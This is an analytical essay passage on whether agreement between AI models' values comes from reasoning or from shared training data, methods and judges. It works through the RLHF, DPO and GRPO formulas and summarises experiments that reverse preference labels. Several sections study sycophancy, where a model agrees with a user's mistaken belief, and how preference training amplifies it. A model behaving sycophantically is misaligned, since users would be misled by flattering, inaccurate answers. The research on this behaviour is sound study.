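Biologists distinguish several ways two species can come to have the same trait. They can inherit it from a common ancestor, as bats and whales did with the corresponding bones in their forelimbs. In convergent evolution, distant lineages reach a similar result from different starting points. Dolphins and ichthyosaurs, a group of extinct reptiles, both became streamlined, although they descended from very different land animals. In parallel evolution, related lineages start with similar bodies and genes and change in the same way under similar pressures. Sticklebacks, which are small fish, moved from the sea into many separate lakes and repeatedly lost most of their armour plates. The difference between parallel and convergent evolution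 is partly one of degree, since any two lineages have a common ancestor if you go back far enough.

Two models that learned a value from the same documents share it because they share a source. If two models started with different documents but were trained with the same recipe, and their separate graders pushed them in the same direction, their agreement probably comes from the similar training. Independent convergence would require two models that differ in both the kind of training and the content, and it is hard to name two leading models that do. The hypothesis that models reach the same values by reasoning needs evidence from such a pair, but the hypothesis that shared training methods produce the agreement doesn't.

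Arbitrary similarities can help detect copying, as the study of descent shows. For example, English words that begin with F often have Spanish counterparts that begin with P, such as *father* and *padre*, or *fish* and *pez*. Neither sound suits the meanings better, so the pattern is good evidence that the languages had a common ancestor. Agreement between two language models on an equally arbitrary ranking of outcomes would similarly suggest a common source, but agreement on an easy choice, such as preferring a kayak to an asteroid strike, would not.

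The analogy to convergent evolution fails when AI companies copy the selection pressure. Dolphins and ichthyosaurs both evolved streamlined bodies because they lived in water, and neither lineage copied that pressure from the other. Two AI companies, however, can use the same judge to score their models' answers. Models that started far apart might then end up alike, which would look like convergent evolution, but a different judge could have pushed both of them somewhere else. A shared judge can therefore confound a claim of value convergence even when the two models have no training documents in common.

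### What makes evidence diverse

Philosophers of science have debated when getting the same result in several ways should make people more confident in it. In 1966, the population biologist Richard Levins pointed out that every mathematical model of an ecosystem contains false simplifications. He recommended looking for results that hold in several models with different simplifications, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Philosophers call results that hold across models in this way robust.

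William Wimsatt later supported this with a simple calculation, which Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* sets out. If each of *n* methods misleads with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that all of them mislead is *pⁿ*. With three methods and *p* = 0.2, that is 0.008.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that Levins's models could not be independent, because his procedure required them to share a biological assumption. They also argued that if all the models are false, the fact that they all imply a result does not make it true. *Going Outside the Model* (Bycroft, 2010) reports their conclusion that nobody had properly defined robustness. The point about independence also applies to language models. If the errors of all three models in the example come from a single shared source, the probability that all three are wrong is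 0.2 instead of 0.008.

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that the shared assumption was what he wanted to test. The models share a core, C, and differ in their other parts, V₁, V₂ and so on. If C implies a result when combined with each admissible alternative, then C implies the result whichever alternative is true. If the alternatives are varied but incomplete, getting the same result with each is weaker evidence that C is responsible.

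By Levins's argument, agreement between varied models is evidence about whatever they have in common. Chinese and American models share reasoning ability, but they also share transformers, web text and training to be harmless. Their agreement supports the claim that something they share produces their values, but it does not show that reasoning is responsible, as the reasoning hypothesis holds.

Schupbach argues that diverse evidence doesn't have to be independent. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water. He tried other kinds of pollen and then inorganic materials, including powdered stone from the Sphinx, and saw the same motion. The experiments were almost identical apart from the particles, so a flaw in the set-up that spoiled one would probably have spoiled the others. But they still ruled out rival explanations, such as a vital force in living matter, which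 could not explain why the stone moved. In Schupbach's account, a new observation adds useful diversity if the favoured hypothesis leads one to expect it and a surviving rival leads one to expect the opposite.

How diverse a pair of language models is therefore depends on the rival explanation being tested. A Chinese model and an American one are a good pair for testing whether models simply absorb the values of the country where they were made, but not for testing whether shared web pages produced the agreement. Two models from the same company would be better for that if the company had trained them on texts with no overlap.

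Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts Schupbach's account for experiments like Brown's but argues that it fails for many mathematical models. Colliding molecules can explain why pollen moves, but the real success of a public health measure can explain why an equation predicts success only if we also assume that the equation is a good guide to the disease. Explaining why language models' answers agree is like explaining Brown's results, because the answers are observations of real systems and a convergence hypothesis proposes a cause for them. But someone who infers from the agreement that the values are *correct* must also assume that the models are good guides to morality.

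### Three questions for any shared input

The definitions and the debate about robustness suggest three questions to ask about any input that two models share:

1. Does the hypothesis name it as given or as the cause?
2. Does it carry information about which value to adopt?
3. Would the agreed value change if someone changed the input?

An input is a scope condition if the hypothesis assumes it as given. It is a mechanism if it is part of the hypothesis as the cause of the models' values, or as a step between the cause and those values. In either case, the input is no reason to discount the agreement as evidence for that hypothesis. The other two questions apply to inputs that the hypothesis leaves out or treats as irrelevant.

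A shared input has to favour some values over others to be a confound. A set of example answers may carry a lot of information about whether divorce is justifiable, while a chip carries none. Training algorithms such as GRPO are harder to classify. GRPO's formula doesn't mention divorce, but the algorithm might still make some values easier to learn than others. An input that carries no information about values is therefore less suspect, but it may still be a confound.

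The question about changing the input is the most informative. Suppose that two pupils learned from the same books, and agree that 7 × 8 is 56 and that the fork goes on the left. They would still have learned that 7 × 8 is 56 from a different competent arithmetic book, but an etiquette book from another country might have taught them to put the fork somewhere else. So the shared books explain their agreement about forks in a way that they don't explain their agreement about multiplication. According to the reasoning hypothesis, agreement about values is like the pupils' agreement about multiplication.

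The change has to stay within the scope of the hypothesis. For the human-record hypothesis, that means replacing one large sample of human writing with another, not with an alien literature. If such a replacement changes the value the models agree on, it is a counterexample to the hypothesis.

If the value stays the same after a shared input is removed, that input becomes a less likely explanation. Lehtinen proposes a similar rule in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, where getting a result without some component should lower one's confidence that the result depends on it. For language models, the rule is safest when applied only to whether the component is *necessary*, because training can contain backup causes. If two models share both documents and a judge, either one might be enough to keep them in agreement. Removing one at a time would then seem to rule out both, so researchers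 would have to remove them together to find out whether they explain the agreement.

### Applying the questions

The answers differ across the four hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Shared method | Same pretraining documents | Distilled outputs | Shared judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Possible confound | Confound | Confound | Confound |
| Method | Scope condition | Confound | Confound | Confound |
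| Human-record | Possible confound | Confound, although common human subject matter is the mechanism | Confound | Confound |
| Forecast | Counts if it lasts | Counts if it lasts | Counts if it lasts | Counts if it lasts |

The method hypothesis takes present training methods as given, and its mechanism would be any tendency of those methods to favour certain values. The reasoning and human-record hypotheses don't depend on any particular method, so a shared method is a possible rival explanation to both. Both entries are marked "possible" because a method, unlike a set of answers, may carry no information about values.

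Documents, outputs and judges carry information about particular values. Copying that information can make two models agree whether or not reasoning, present methods or human writing in general would have made them agree. The procedure for using a judge's scores is part of the training method, but the judge's opinion about which answers deserve high scores is content. According to the method hypothesis, models would develop the same values even if their judges had other opinions.

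The human-record hypothesis attributes agreement between models to what human documents have in common. A Chinese novel and an English court record may both show that people resent broken promises, because both are about people. If one model learns from the novel, another from the court record, and they agree about promises, the mechanism is the common subject matter. If both models learn from the same novel, they may also pick up its author's more unusual opinions, and we can't tell from their agreement alone whether a shared view is particular to that author or common in human writing.

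Distilled outputs are to some extent a digest of human writing, so a defender of the human-record hypothesis might count them as part of its mechanism. But the model that generated them had usually been through preference optimisation, so they also pass on the preferences of one developer's graders. Similarly, human judges may well have widely shared values, but the human-record hypothesis is about what models learn from writing, and a claim about what they learn from being graded by people is a different hypothesis.

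The forecast depends only on whether the shared inputs last. A web archive that both companies will use again next year supports it more than a batch of outputs that one company obtained from a rival once and cannot obtain again, unless the company keeps reusing the batch.

### Can a theorist write the confounds into the hypothesis?

Whenever a critic finds a shared input, a theorist can turn that confound into a scope condition by adding the input to the hypothesis as a given. Asking what the hypothesis names doesn't prevent this, but each addition narrows the hypothesis.

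Suppose a theorist claims that any capable reasoner will reach certain values. If the theorist limits the claim to models trained with present methods, it no longer covers systems built in other ways. If the models must also be trained on the usual web text, the claim no longer covers those that learn from a separate archive. If they must also be trained with the usual judges, the theorist is claiming little more than that similar training produces similar models, which hardly anyone disputes.

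The narrow hypothesis is at least as probable as the broad one, because the broad one implies it. But a theorist who answers critics by defending the narrow hypothesis can't then draw conclusions from the broad one. If both predict equally well that today's Chinese and American models will agree, that agreement gives no reason to prefer the broad one. Evidence for the broad hypothesis over the narrow one has to come from cases the narrow one doesn't cover, such as a model trained with different documents and different judges.

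Adding a condition can make a claim more accurate rather than evade a problem. The claim that water boils at 100°C needs the condition "at sea-level pressure" because pressure changes the boiling point, which anyone with a thermometer can check by boiling water on a mountain. To check a condition like "on the usual web text", researchers would have to train a model on something else and see whether its values differed.

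## Training methods considered apart from what they are trained on

Chinese and American companies train their models with many of the same algorithms. This could explain why the models agree about values only if the algorithms themselves favour some values over others, or if companies adopt them together with training content that does. The formulas behind RLHF, DPO and GRPO imply that if a company kept the algorithm but reversed every judgement about which answers are good, its model would move in the opposite direction. Researchers have now tried this reversal on real models.

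### The reward and the reference policy

RLHF favours answers that score well but penalises the model for moving away from the reference policy, which is the model as it stood before this stage. Take a single prompt. Let π₀(*y*) be the probability that the reference policy gives the answer *y*, π(*y*) the probability after training, and *r*(*y*) the reward model's score for that answer. Training tries to maximise

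(average of *r*(*y*) over the new model's answers) − β × KL(π, π₀)

KL(π, π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. The developer chooses β, which sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference policy.

The best possible set of probabilities is

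π₁(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. With π₁ defined this way, the quantity to maximise equals β log *Z* − β × KL(π, π₁). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is at its highest, zero, only when π is the same as π₁.

Suppose the prompt is "Should adults obey their parents about whom to marry?" The reference policy answers "no" with probability 0.7 and "yes" with probability 0.3. The graders prefer "no", so "no" gets a reward of 1 and "yes" gets 0. With β = 1, the weight on "no" becomes 0.7 × *e*, or about 1.90, while the weight on "yes" stays at 0.3. The new probability of "no" is 1.90/2.20, or 0.86. The table gives this probability for graders who prefer "no" and graders who prefer "yes", at two values of β.

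| Answer that earns the reward | Probability of "no" with β = 1 | Probability of "no" with β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| "Yes" | 0.46 | 0.04 |

β affects how far the model moves, but only the reward determines the direction. If both answers earned the same reward, the probability would stay at 0.7 for any β. The model starts from the reference policy, whose 0.7 came from pretraining text and example answers. Both the reward and the reference policy therefore come from training content.

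A shared training method can still make it matter more whether the companies' graders agree. Suppose one company's model initially answers "no" with probability 0.7 and another's with probability 0.3, and both companies use the same algorithm with β = 0.25. If both sets of graders reward "no", the probabilities rise to 0.99 and 0.96, and most of the initial difference disappears. If the second company's graders reward "yes" instead, its model's probability of answering "no" falls to 0.01, and the two models almost always disagree.

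The formula describes an ideal in which training can set the probability of every answer to every prompt separately. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so rewarding one answer also changes others, and developers stop training before the network reaches the optimum. Because of these differences, a method could push models toward particular values whatever the training content, but the objective itself doesn't.

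### DPO and GRPO

DPO starts from the same optimum and works backwards. Rearranging the formula gives the reward as

*r*(*y*) = β log(π₁(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + β log *Z*

DPO combines this with the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a grader prefers answer *w* to answer *l* is σ(*r*(*w*) − *r*(*l*)), with σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). A reward gap of 1, for example, means that graders prefer the better answer about 73% of the time. The term with *Z* is the same for both answers, so it cancels. For each pair, training then minimises

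−log σ( β log[π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)] − β log[π(*l*)/π₀(*l*)] )

In the example with β = 1, "no" rose from 0.70 to 0.86 and "yes" fell from 0.30 to 0.14. Apart from rounding, the logarithms of the ratios 0.86/0.70 and 0.14/0.30 differ by 1, which is the reward gap. DPO therefore has the same target probabilities as RLHF, provided that graders choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes and the pairs cover enough of the possible answers. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers reverses the sign of the expression inside σ, so training shifts the probabilities in the opposite direction.

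The training target is less well defined when graders are unanimous. No finite reward gap fits a unanimous preference, so the loss keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero. How far the model moves then depends heavily on how long and how fast the developer trains it.

GRPO replaces the raw reward with a comparison inside a group of sampled answers. The advantage of answer *i* is

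*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose that two of eight sampled answers are "yes" and six are "no", and the judge gives 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no". The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each "yes" gets an advantage of +1.73 and each "no" gets −0.58. A judge with the opposite opinion would give the same numbers with the signs reversed.

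GRPO can reinforce only answers that the model already gives sometimes. If all eight answers are "no", they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them, even if the judge would score "yes" much higher. Content from earlier training can therefore persist under GRPO even without a KL penalty, which some developers leave out. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), for instance, describes Olmo 3's reinforcement learning as a variant of GRPO with no such penalty.

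The transformer architecture determines even less about a model's opinions. It fixes how information passes between tokens, how many layers process it and how many weights there are, but training sets the weights. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) clearly demonstrate the effect of training data. They used SFT to train eleven copies of the same Llama base model on paraphrased American survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. The prompts were the same for every copy, but the share of Democratic answers rose from 0% to 100% across the copies, in steps of ten percentage points. When tested on the original wording of the questions, the models gave the Democratic answer between 0% and 99% of the time.

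### Where the methods came from

Most of these methods reached Chinese companies from American groups. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. That year, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and the London company DeepMind showed how to train a system from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. OpenAI also published proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that early RLHF relied on. OpenAI used both to train an instruction-following language model in 2022, and a Stanford group published DPO in 2023. Alibaba's first Qwen models used RLHF with PPO, and DeepSeek trained its first chat models with DPO.

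DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published GRPO in a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, and American developers have since adopted it, including the Olmo 3 team, which modified it.

The two countries' methods are therefore not independent. But GRPO only specifies how to compare rewards, so a company that borrows it still needs a source of rewards. The bigger risk is that companies copy training content along with the method. Published recipes usually come with datasets and reward models, and a team that wants to reproduce a result has good reason to use them. Someone who sees that two companies both use DPO might then attribute their models' agreement to the algorithm when the cause was a dataset both had downloaded.

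### *Value Drifts*

Separating the effects of training methods from those of training content takes an experiment that varies one at a time. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this in *Value Drifts* with American and Chinese base models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, at sizes from 3 to 8 billion weights. They asked each model 550 questions, five times each, on 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. The questions were adapted from prompts written by people in 75 countries. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. The team measured drift as the change in a stance's average probability over a stage of training. The choice of rater seems to have mattered little, since Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o to 93% of 25,000 answers.

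The researchers first kept the training method fixed (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and changed the content. They used two datasets: WildChat, which consists of real conversations between people and chatbots, and Alpaca, which consists of instructions and answers generated by an older OpenAI model. Training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The contrast was the same in the smaller Qwen model, so the choice of dataset had a similar effect on a Chinese and an American base model.

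The datasets explain why the model trained on WildChat became neutral and the one trained on Alpaca became supportive. Among conversations relevant to the 11 topics, about 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. In a sample of the neutral WildChat conversations, 62% were refusals rather than balanced answers. Both datasets are meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to have views on immigration. The comparison isn't perfectly clean because the WildChat training set has more than five times as many examples as Alpaca's and different kinds of prompts, but neither difference would obviously produce those stances.

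Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference optimisation to the resulting models. They used two popular public datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 pairs each. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, while HH-RLHF compares answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. They tried PPO, DPO and SimPO, a relative of DPO that drops the reference policy and requires the preferred answer to beat the rejected one by a fixed margin.

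They describe the resulting drift as minimal to none, but some of their results for UltraFeedback show larger shifts. Support for action on climate change rose by 0.27 under SimPO and by 0.20 under PPO, and support for immigration rose by 0.18 under SimPO. Most of the other changes were around 0.1 or less. The 0.27 shift is smaller than the 0.38 from SFT, but it isn't negligible.

Their explanation for the generally small changes is convincing, though. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly take the same stance and differ in tone, length or style. Under the RLHF formula, two answers that earn equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from before training. If graders reward clear writing, and supporters and opponents of immigration write equally clearly, training does not shift the model's stance on immigration. Two companies could therefore both run DPO on UltraFeedback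 and barely change many of their models' values, and the agreement between the models on those values would have to come from another source.

### Reversing the labels

To check whether the data or the algorithms had limited the drift, the team built a dataset of answers that deliberately differed in values. For each of 9,453 prompts, a large Qwen model wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. The team trained models on these pairs twice, first with the supporting answers marked as preferred and then with the opposing ones. Only the labels changed, while the texts, starting models and settings stayed the same.

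The table shows some results for the smaller Llama model after SFT on WildChat. Each figure is the change in the average probability of the stance the labels favoured, so a positive number means the model moved toward that stance.

| Topic | PPO, labels for | PPO, labels against | DPO, labels for | DPO, labels against | SimPO, labels for | SimPO, labels against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
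| Climate change action | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Death penalty | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.81 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Immigration | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Racism | 0.00 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The DPO results closely match what the formulas imply. The same algorithm made one copy of the model far more supportive of abortion and another far more opposed. DPO raised the favoured stance in 43 of 44 cases, counting all 11 topics, both sets of labels and both WildChat-trained models in the appendix (one Llama and one Qwen).

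Racism was the exception. The Llama model's support for racism fell slightly when the labels favoured racist answers, and both support and opposition rose when they favoured anti-racist ones. The Qwen model that wrote the pairs may have refused to produce racist text, or GPT-4o may have counted some answers that took racism seriously as "supporting" the topic. The problem probably lies in the data or the measurement, because results on racism were also odd in a model trained on Alpaca.

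The main text of *Value Drifts* says that DPO only partly shifts a model's existing stance when the labels go against it, and reports a 0.46 rise in *support* for the immigration run with opposing labels. That figure appears to be mislabelled, because the appendix gives 0.46 as the rise in *opposition* and shows support falling by 0.06. The results for abortion and the death penalty also show that the general claim fits some topics better than others.

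The effect of the algorithm is harder to interpret than the effect of the labels. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small movements to its KL penalty and SimPO's to its margin, which weakens the training signal once the preferred answer is far enough ahead. But they ran DPO with a learning rate of 0.00001, twenty times the rate they used for the other two. They took these settings from earlier work, so each algorithm ran roughly as practitioners would run it. Still, some of DPO's larger effect may come from the bigger steps that a higher learning rate produces.

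PPO also sometimes caused large shifts. In models first trained on Alpaca, labels against immigration raised opposition by 0.37 under PPO, compared with 0.26 under DPO, and PPO raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54. The appendix has separate tables for Llama and Qwen after Alpaca training, but every drift magnitude in them is identical to two decimal places. One table is almost certainly a copy of the other, so these results should count as evidence about only one model.

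The paper's account of β in DPO is also puzzling. It says that smaller values keep the model closer to the reference policy, which is the reverse of the usual reading and of what the paper says about PPO. In the worked example above, lowering β from 1 to 0.25 moved the model much further, but the team reports that an experiment confirmed its version. The explanation may be that the slope of the DPO loss is proportional to β when training starts, so a small β can weaken each step, and the model might then move less in a short run. However, many optimisers largely cancel a constant factor like this, so the paper's account may just be an error. Either way, β affects how far the model moves but doesn't determine which stance it is trained toward.

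These experiments are evidence against the method hypothesis, the claim that present training methods lead models to the same values whatever content they learn from, provided it is varied. If the hypothesis were right, the two copies should have shown some sign of converging despite the reversed labels, but under DPO they moved apart. A defender could reply that 9,453 pairs with perfectly consistent labels are not "adequately varied", and that training on a larger mixture of opinions might give a different result.

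### Mixtures of opinion

The experiments of Liu and colleagues partly answer this reply, because most of their training sets mix opposing opinions. They compared opinions by party, by education (college graduates against people with no more than a high school education) and by religion (evangelical Protestants against everyone else). They trained Llama, Qwen and OLMo 2 base models with SFT alone or with SFT followed by DPO, GRPO or both. In the main comparison, they used an even mixture in every stage except the last, where they varied one side's share from 0% to 100%.

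The eleven mixtures are symmetrical, so if the training methods favoured one side, that side should average more than half of the agreement. On questions that training had covered, each group's share of the agreement averaged between 48% and 52% for every model and every pair of groups. On questions that training had not covered, the averages were between about 49% and 53% for Llama and OLMo, while Qwen's answers leaned slightly towards Democrats, graduates and non-evangelicals, with averages of 55% to 57%. Llama and OLMo had the same training and showed no comparable lean, so Qwen's lean probably comes from its pretraining.

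The training method changed how much the models exaggerated the majority in their training data. When Llama learned from unbalanced mixtures of party opinion, it sided with the majority more often than the mixture warranted. The excess averaged 18 percentage points after SFT followed by DPO, 11 points after SFT followed by GRPO, and almost nothing after SFT, DPO and then GRPO. So if two companies' data contain the same mild tilt, using DPO could give both models a strong one. The exaggeration mostly disappeared on questions that training had not covered, although the models still moved towards the majority there.

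Reasoning before answering also reduced the exaggeration. It brought the models' answers closer to the proportions in the training data, but models trained on different mixtures did not reach the same opinion. This is at most weak evidence against the reasoning hypothesis, because GPT-5.4 had written the reasoning examples for SFT and DPO to justify answers the researchers had already chosen, and GRPO rewarded models for reaching a set answer.

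Methods also differed in how much of an earlier preference they left in place. Liu and colleagues started with models that already leaned towards one party and tried to bring them back to an even balance. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture always worked. With DPO, a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing answers. When GRPO followed DPO, four of the eleven Llama models, five of the Qwen models and eight of the OLMo models never reached an even balance under any mixture.

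The team ran GRPO without a KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain this last result. The more likely reason is that a model which nearly always gives the Republican answer will give it all eight times, and because all eight answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. Two models whose earlier training differed can therefore end up with different values even if their final training used the same method and data.

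### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Liu and Bhatia both designed their data to contain value differences. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* instead follows an ordinary assistant, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, through its developers' actual training. It uses 43,960 requests, each forcing a choice between two of 265 values, such as "playfulness & humor" or "trauma responsiveness". A language model scored how strongly each response favoured either value, and the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the scores to rank all 265 values.

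The ranking changed most during the SFT that made Olmo an assistant and during DPO. It changed less in an earlier round of SFT on reasoning, and least in reinforcement learning. Safety-related values rose during SFT, which included examples designed to teach safe behaviour, then fell during DPO.

The proposed explanation for why the final stage had little effect is that it rewarded only answers that a program could check. This is plausible, since a test of whether code runs doesn't distinguish between views on sexual freedom. But "only" seems too strong. A Qwen3 model graded responses to general chat prompts when the reasoning version went through this stage, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* states that the Instruct version went through the same stage. Perhaps the Qwen3 model's scores depended mostly on quality, or perhaps there was too little training for them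 to matter.

Other traits show a similar pattern, with exceptions. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that Olmo 3's tendency to agree with users for the sake of it more than doubled after DPO and persisted through reinforcement learning. The content of the DPO data also mattered, as training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged produced less of this tendency than training only on pairs from a large and a small Qwen model. By contrast, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) finds no systematic change in Olmo 3's attitude to risky choices from either DPO or reinforcement learning.

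The Olmo study also ran a shortened version of DPO with the preferred and rejected answers swapped, and the values associated with refusing requests rose. With the original labels, the changes were smaller and harder to predict. The researchers conclude that making this model safer was easier than undoing the safety it had already learned. Reversing the labels therefore changed the direction of the shift, but the two shifts differed in size because the starting model already leaned one way.

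The labels alone don't always predict how training will change a model. In another run, the researchers applied DPO to harmlessness data from HH-RLHF, in which the preferred answer is the safer of the two, and Olmo became less safe. Even the preferred answers were much less safe than Olmo's own answers would have been. DPO compares only the two answers in each pair, so when neither is a refusal, a model can learn to favour the better of two bad answers and become less likely to refuse.

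*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior* (2026) also finds that training can have effects nobody selected. It fine-tuned models on subsets of existing preference datasets, each chosen to express one of 15 values. The models also came to express related values and sometimes contrasting ones, and they became more validating and sycophantic whichever value the researchers had selected. This shared effect could come from the method or from something all the subsets had in common.

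### Refusal behind the rankings

Many of the 265 values in the Olmo study measured much the same thing. For some, the response that best expresses the value is nearly always a refusal. Declining to copy a protected work, for example, expresses respect for intellectual property. The researchers gave each value a refusal score, the share of its top-rated responses that were refusals, and found that many of the correlations between these scores and the value rankings of 12 leading models were strong. Claude models tended to rank high-refusal values near the top, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 ranked them near the bottom.

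A long list of values can therefore exaggerate how much two models have in common. If both refuse readily, they will agree about dozens of values that all depend on refusing. A developer can change how readily a model refuses with a modest amount of data. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a short paper by Sun, Conmy and Engels from the same project, reports that they could predict how Olmo's values would shift during DPO from the training data alone, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between predicted and actual changes. But most of the shift came from Olmo becoming less likely to refuse, and Sun and colleagues think their method was probably just detecting that.

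The researchers wrote a second version of the test, with milder requests and no refusals among the model responses used for scoring. Changes in the values it measured still correlated with the old refusal scores, though less strongly. So the values seem to share something broader than refusal, perhaps general caution.

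## Value tendencies that training methods introduce themselves

The RLHF objective favours no particular answer, but real algorithms normalise by answer length or cap the size of updates, and they learn from graders with their own habits. If one of these details pushed models toward a particular value regardless of what the graders wanted, it would be a mechanism for the method hypothesis and a confound for the reasoning hypothesis.

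### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what a user seems to believe even when the user is wrong. It often grows during preference optimisation, so it looks like a product of the method. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it should grow. Suppose that the reference policy agrees with a mistaken user with probability *p*. Let *m*₁ be the average of exp(*r*/β) over its agreeing answers, and *m*₀ the average over the answers that correct the user. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, the probability of agreeing changes by

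*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*

with *Z* as before. Only *m*₁ − *m*₀ can be negative, so the rewards again determine the direction. With *p* = 0.3 and β = 1, the probability of agreeing rises to 0.41 if every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correcting one. If the correcting answers score 0.5 more, it falls to 0.21.

To test whether real reward models favour sycophancy, the team took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the questions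 where the rewards favoured agreement, and less common on the others. This procedure doesn't change the model's weights, so the increase can't depend on a quirk of PPO or DPO.

The bias in the rewards probably comes from the raters. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of human preference data that found raters favour answers matching the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. Raters may find such answers more supportive, or they may share the user's mistaken beliefs. If shared mistakes matter, the problem should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, though this is a conjecture. A common preference among raters for such answers could also explain why models in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior* became more sycophantic whichever value the researchers had selected, since all the training sets came from existing preference data.

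A sycophantic model agrees with a supporter of immigration and then with an opponent, so sycophancy does not give models a common opinion. Two sycophantic models will, however, give matching answers to a question that hints at the user's view, and researchers can detect this by asking again with the opposite hint. On such questions sycophancy is a confound for both the reasoning and the method hypotheses, because different raters could have removed it without any change to the algorithm. Deference to the user could itself be counted as a value, and perhaps human raters everywhere reward it, but that would be a regularity in human raters rather than in training methods.

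### Longer and shorter answers

Length bias more plausibly comes from the algorithm itself. In its original form, GRPO divides each answer's contribution to training by the number of tokens in the answer. Suppose two correct answers both have an advantage of +1, and one has 100 tokens while the other has 400. Each token contributes 0.01 in the short answer and 0.0025 in the long one, so training reinforces the short answer more strongly. For two wrong answers of the same lengths with an advantage of −1, the long one gets a milder penalty per token. GRPO thus favours short answers among those it rewards and long answers among those it penalises, even if the judge's scores don't depend on length.

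*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) suggests that this bias partly explains why the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, kept getting longer during training. It also finds the bias in several popular open-source versions of PPO whose code also divides by length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the explanation with an experiment in which a model trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer answers than one trained only on correct answers. The size of the effect is less certain. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the contributions of good and bad answers roughly balance in GRPO, so the bias matters little there, but it is stronger in GSPO, a variant that applies its limits to whole answers instead of single tokens.

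Length bias can be a mechanism under the method hypothesis only if length affects values. It might, because a long answer has more room for caveats, and a researcher might score a heavily qualified answer as neutral. Two companies using the same algorithm could then both produce models that seem moderate. This could also confound the reasoning hypothesis. But the evidence is mostly about mathematics, where a long answer is usually just a long calculation, so it is not enough to conclude that GRPO makes models moderate on questions such as euthanasia.

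### When graders disagree

Suppose 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a model trained to maximise reward with no KL penalty will give the first answer every time. The penalty prevents this but introduces a different bias. When the penalty's weight, β, is 1, the trained model's odds between two answers are the reference policy's odds multiplied by the graders' odds. If the reference policy answers "no" 80% of the time and 60% of graders prefer "no", the new odds are 4 × 1.5 = 6, so the trained model answers "no" 86% of the time. Training has moved the model further from the graders' 60%, even though the reward model matched their preferences exactly.

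In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the reference policy gives one answer almost all the probability and the minority answer never recovers. They looked for this in two older Meta models, Llama 2 and OPT, by sampling pairs of answers and comparing their probabilities. In many pairs, the reference policy strongly favoured one answer, while the reward model's preferences were more even. However, they suspect that the imbalance came from differences in length. Every extra token makes a text less probable, so a model can show this pattern without having a lopsided opinion.

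The multiplication doesn't always concentrate probability. If 60% of graders had preferred "yes" in the example, the model's probability of "no" would have fallen from 80% to 73%. Training narrows the range of answers when the graders lean the same way as the reference policy, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they usually do. People tend to like text that is familiar and predictable, which is also the text to which a base model gives high probability. The paper represents this as a reward equal to an answer's true quality plus α × log π₀(*y*), where α measures how much graders like typical text. Putting this reward into the RLHF formula gives

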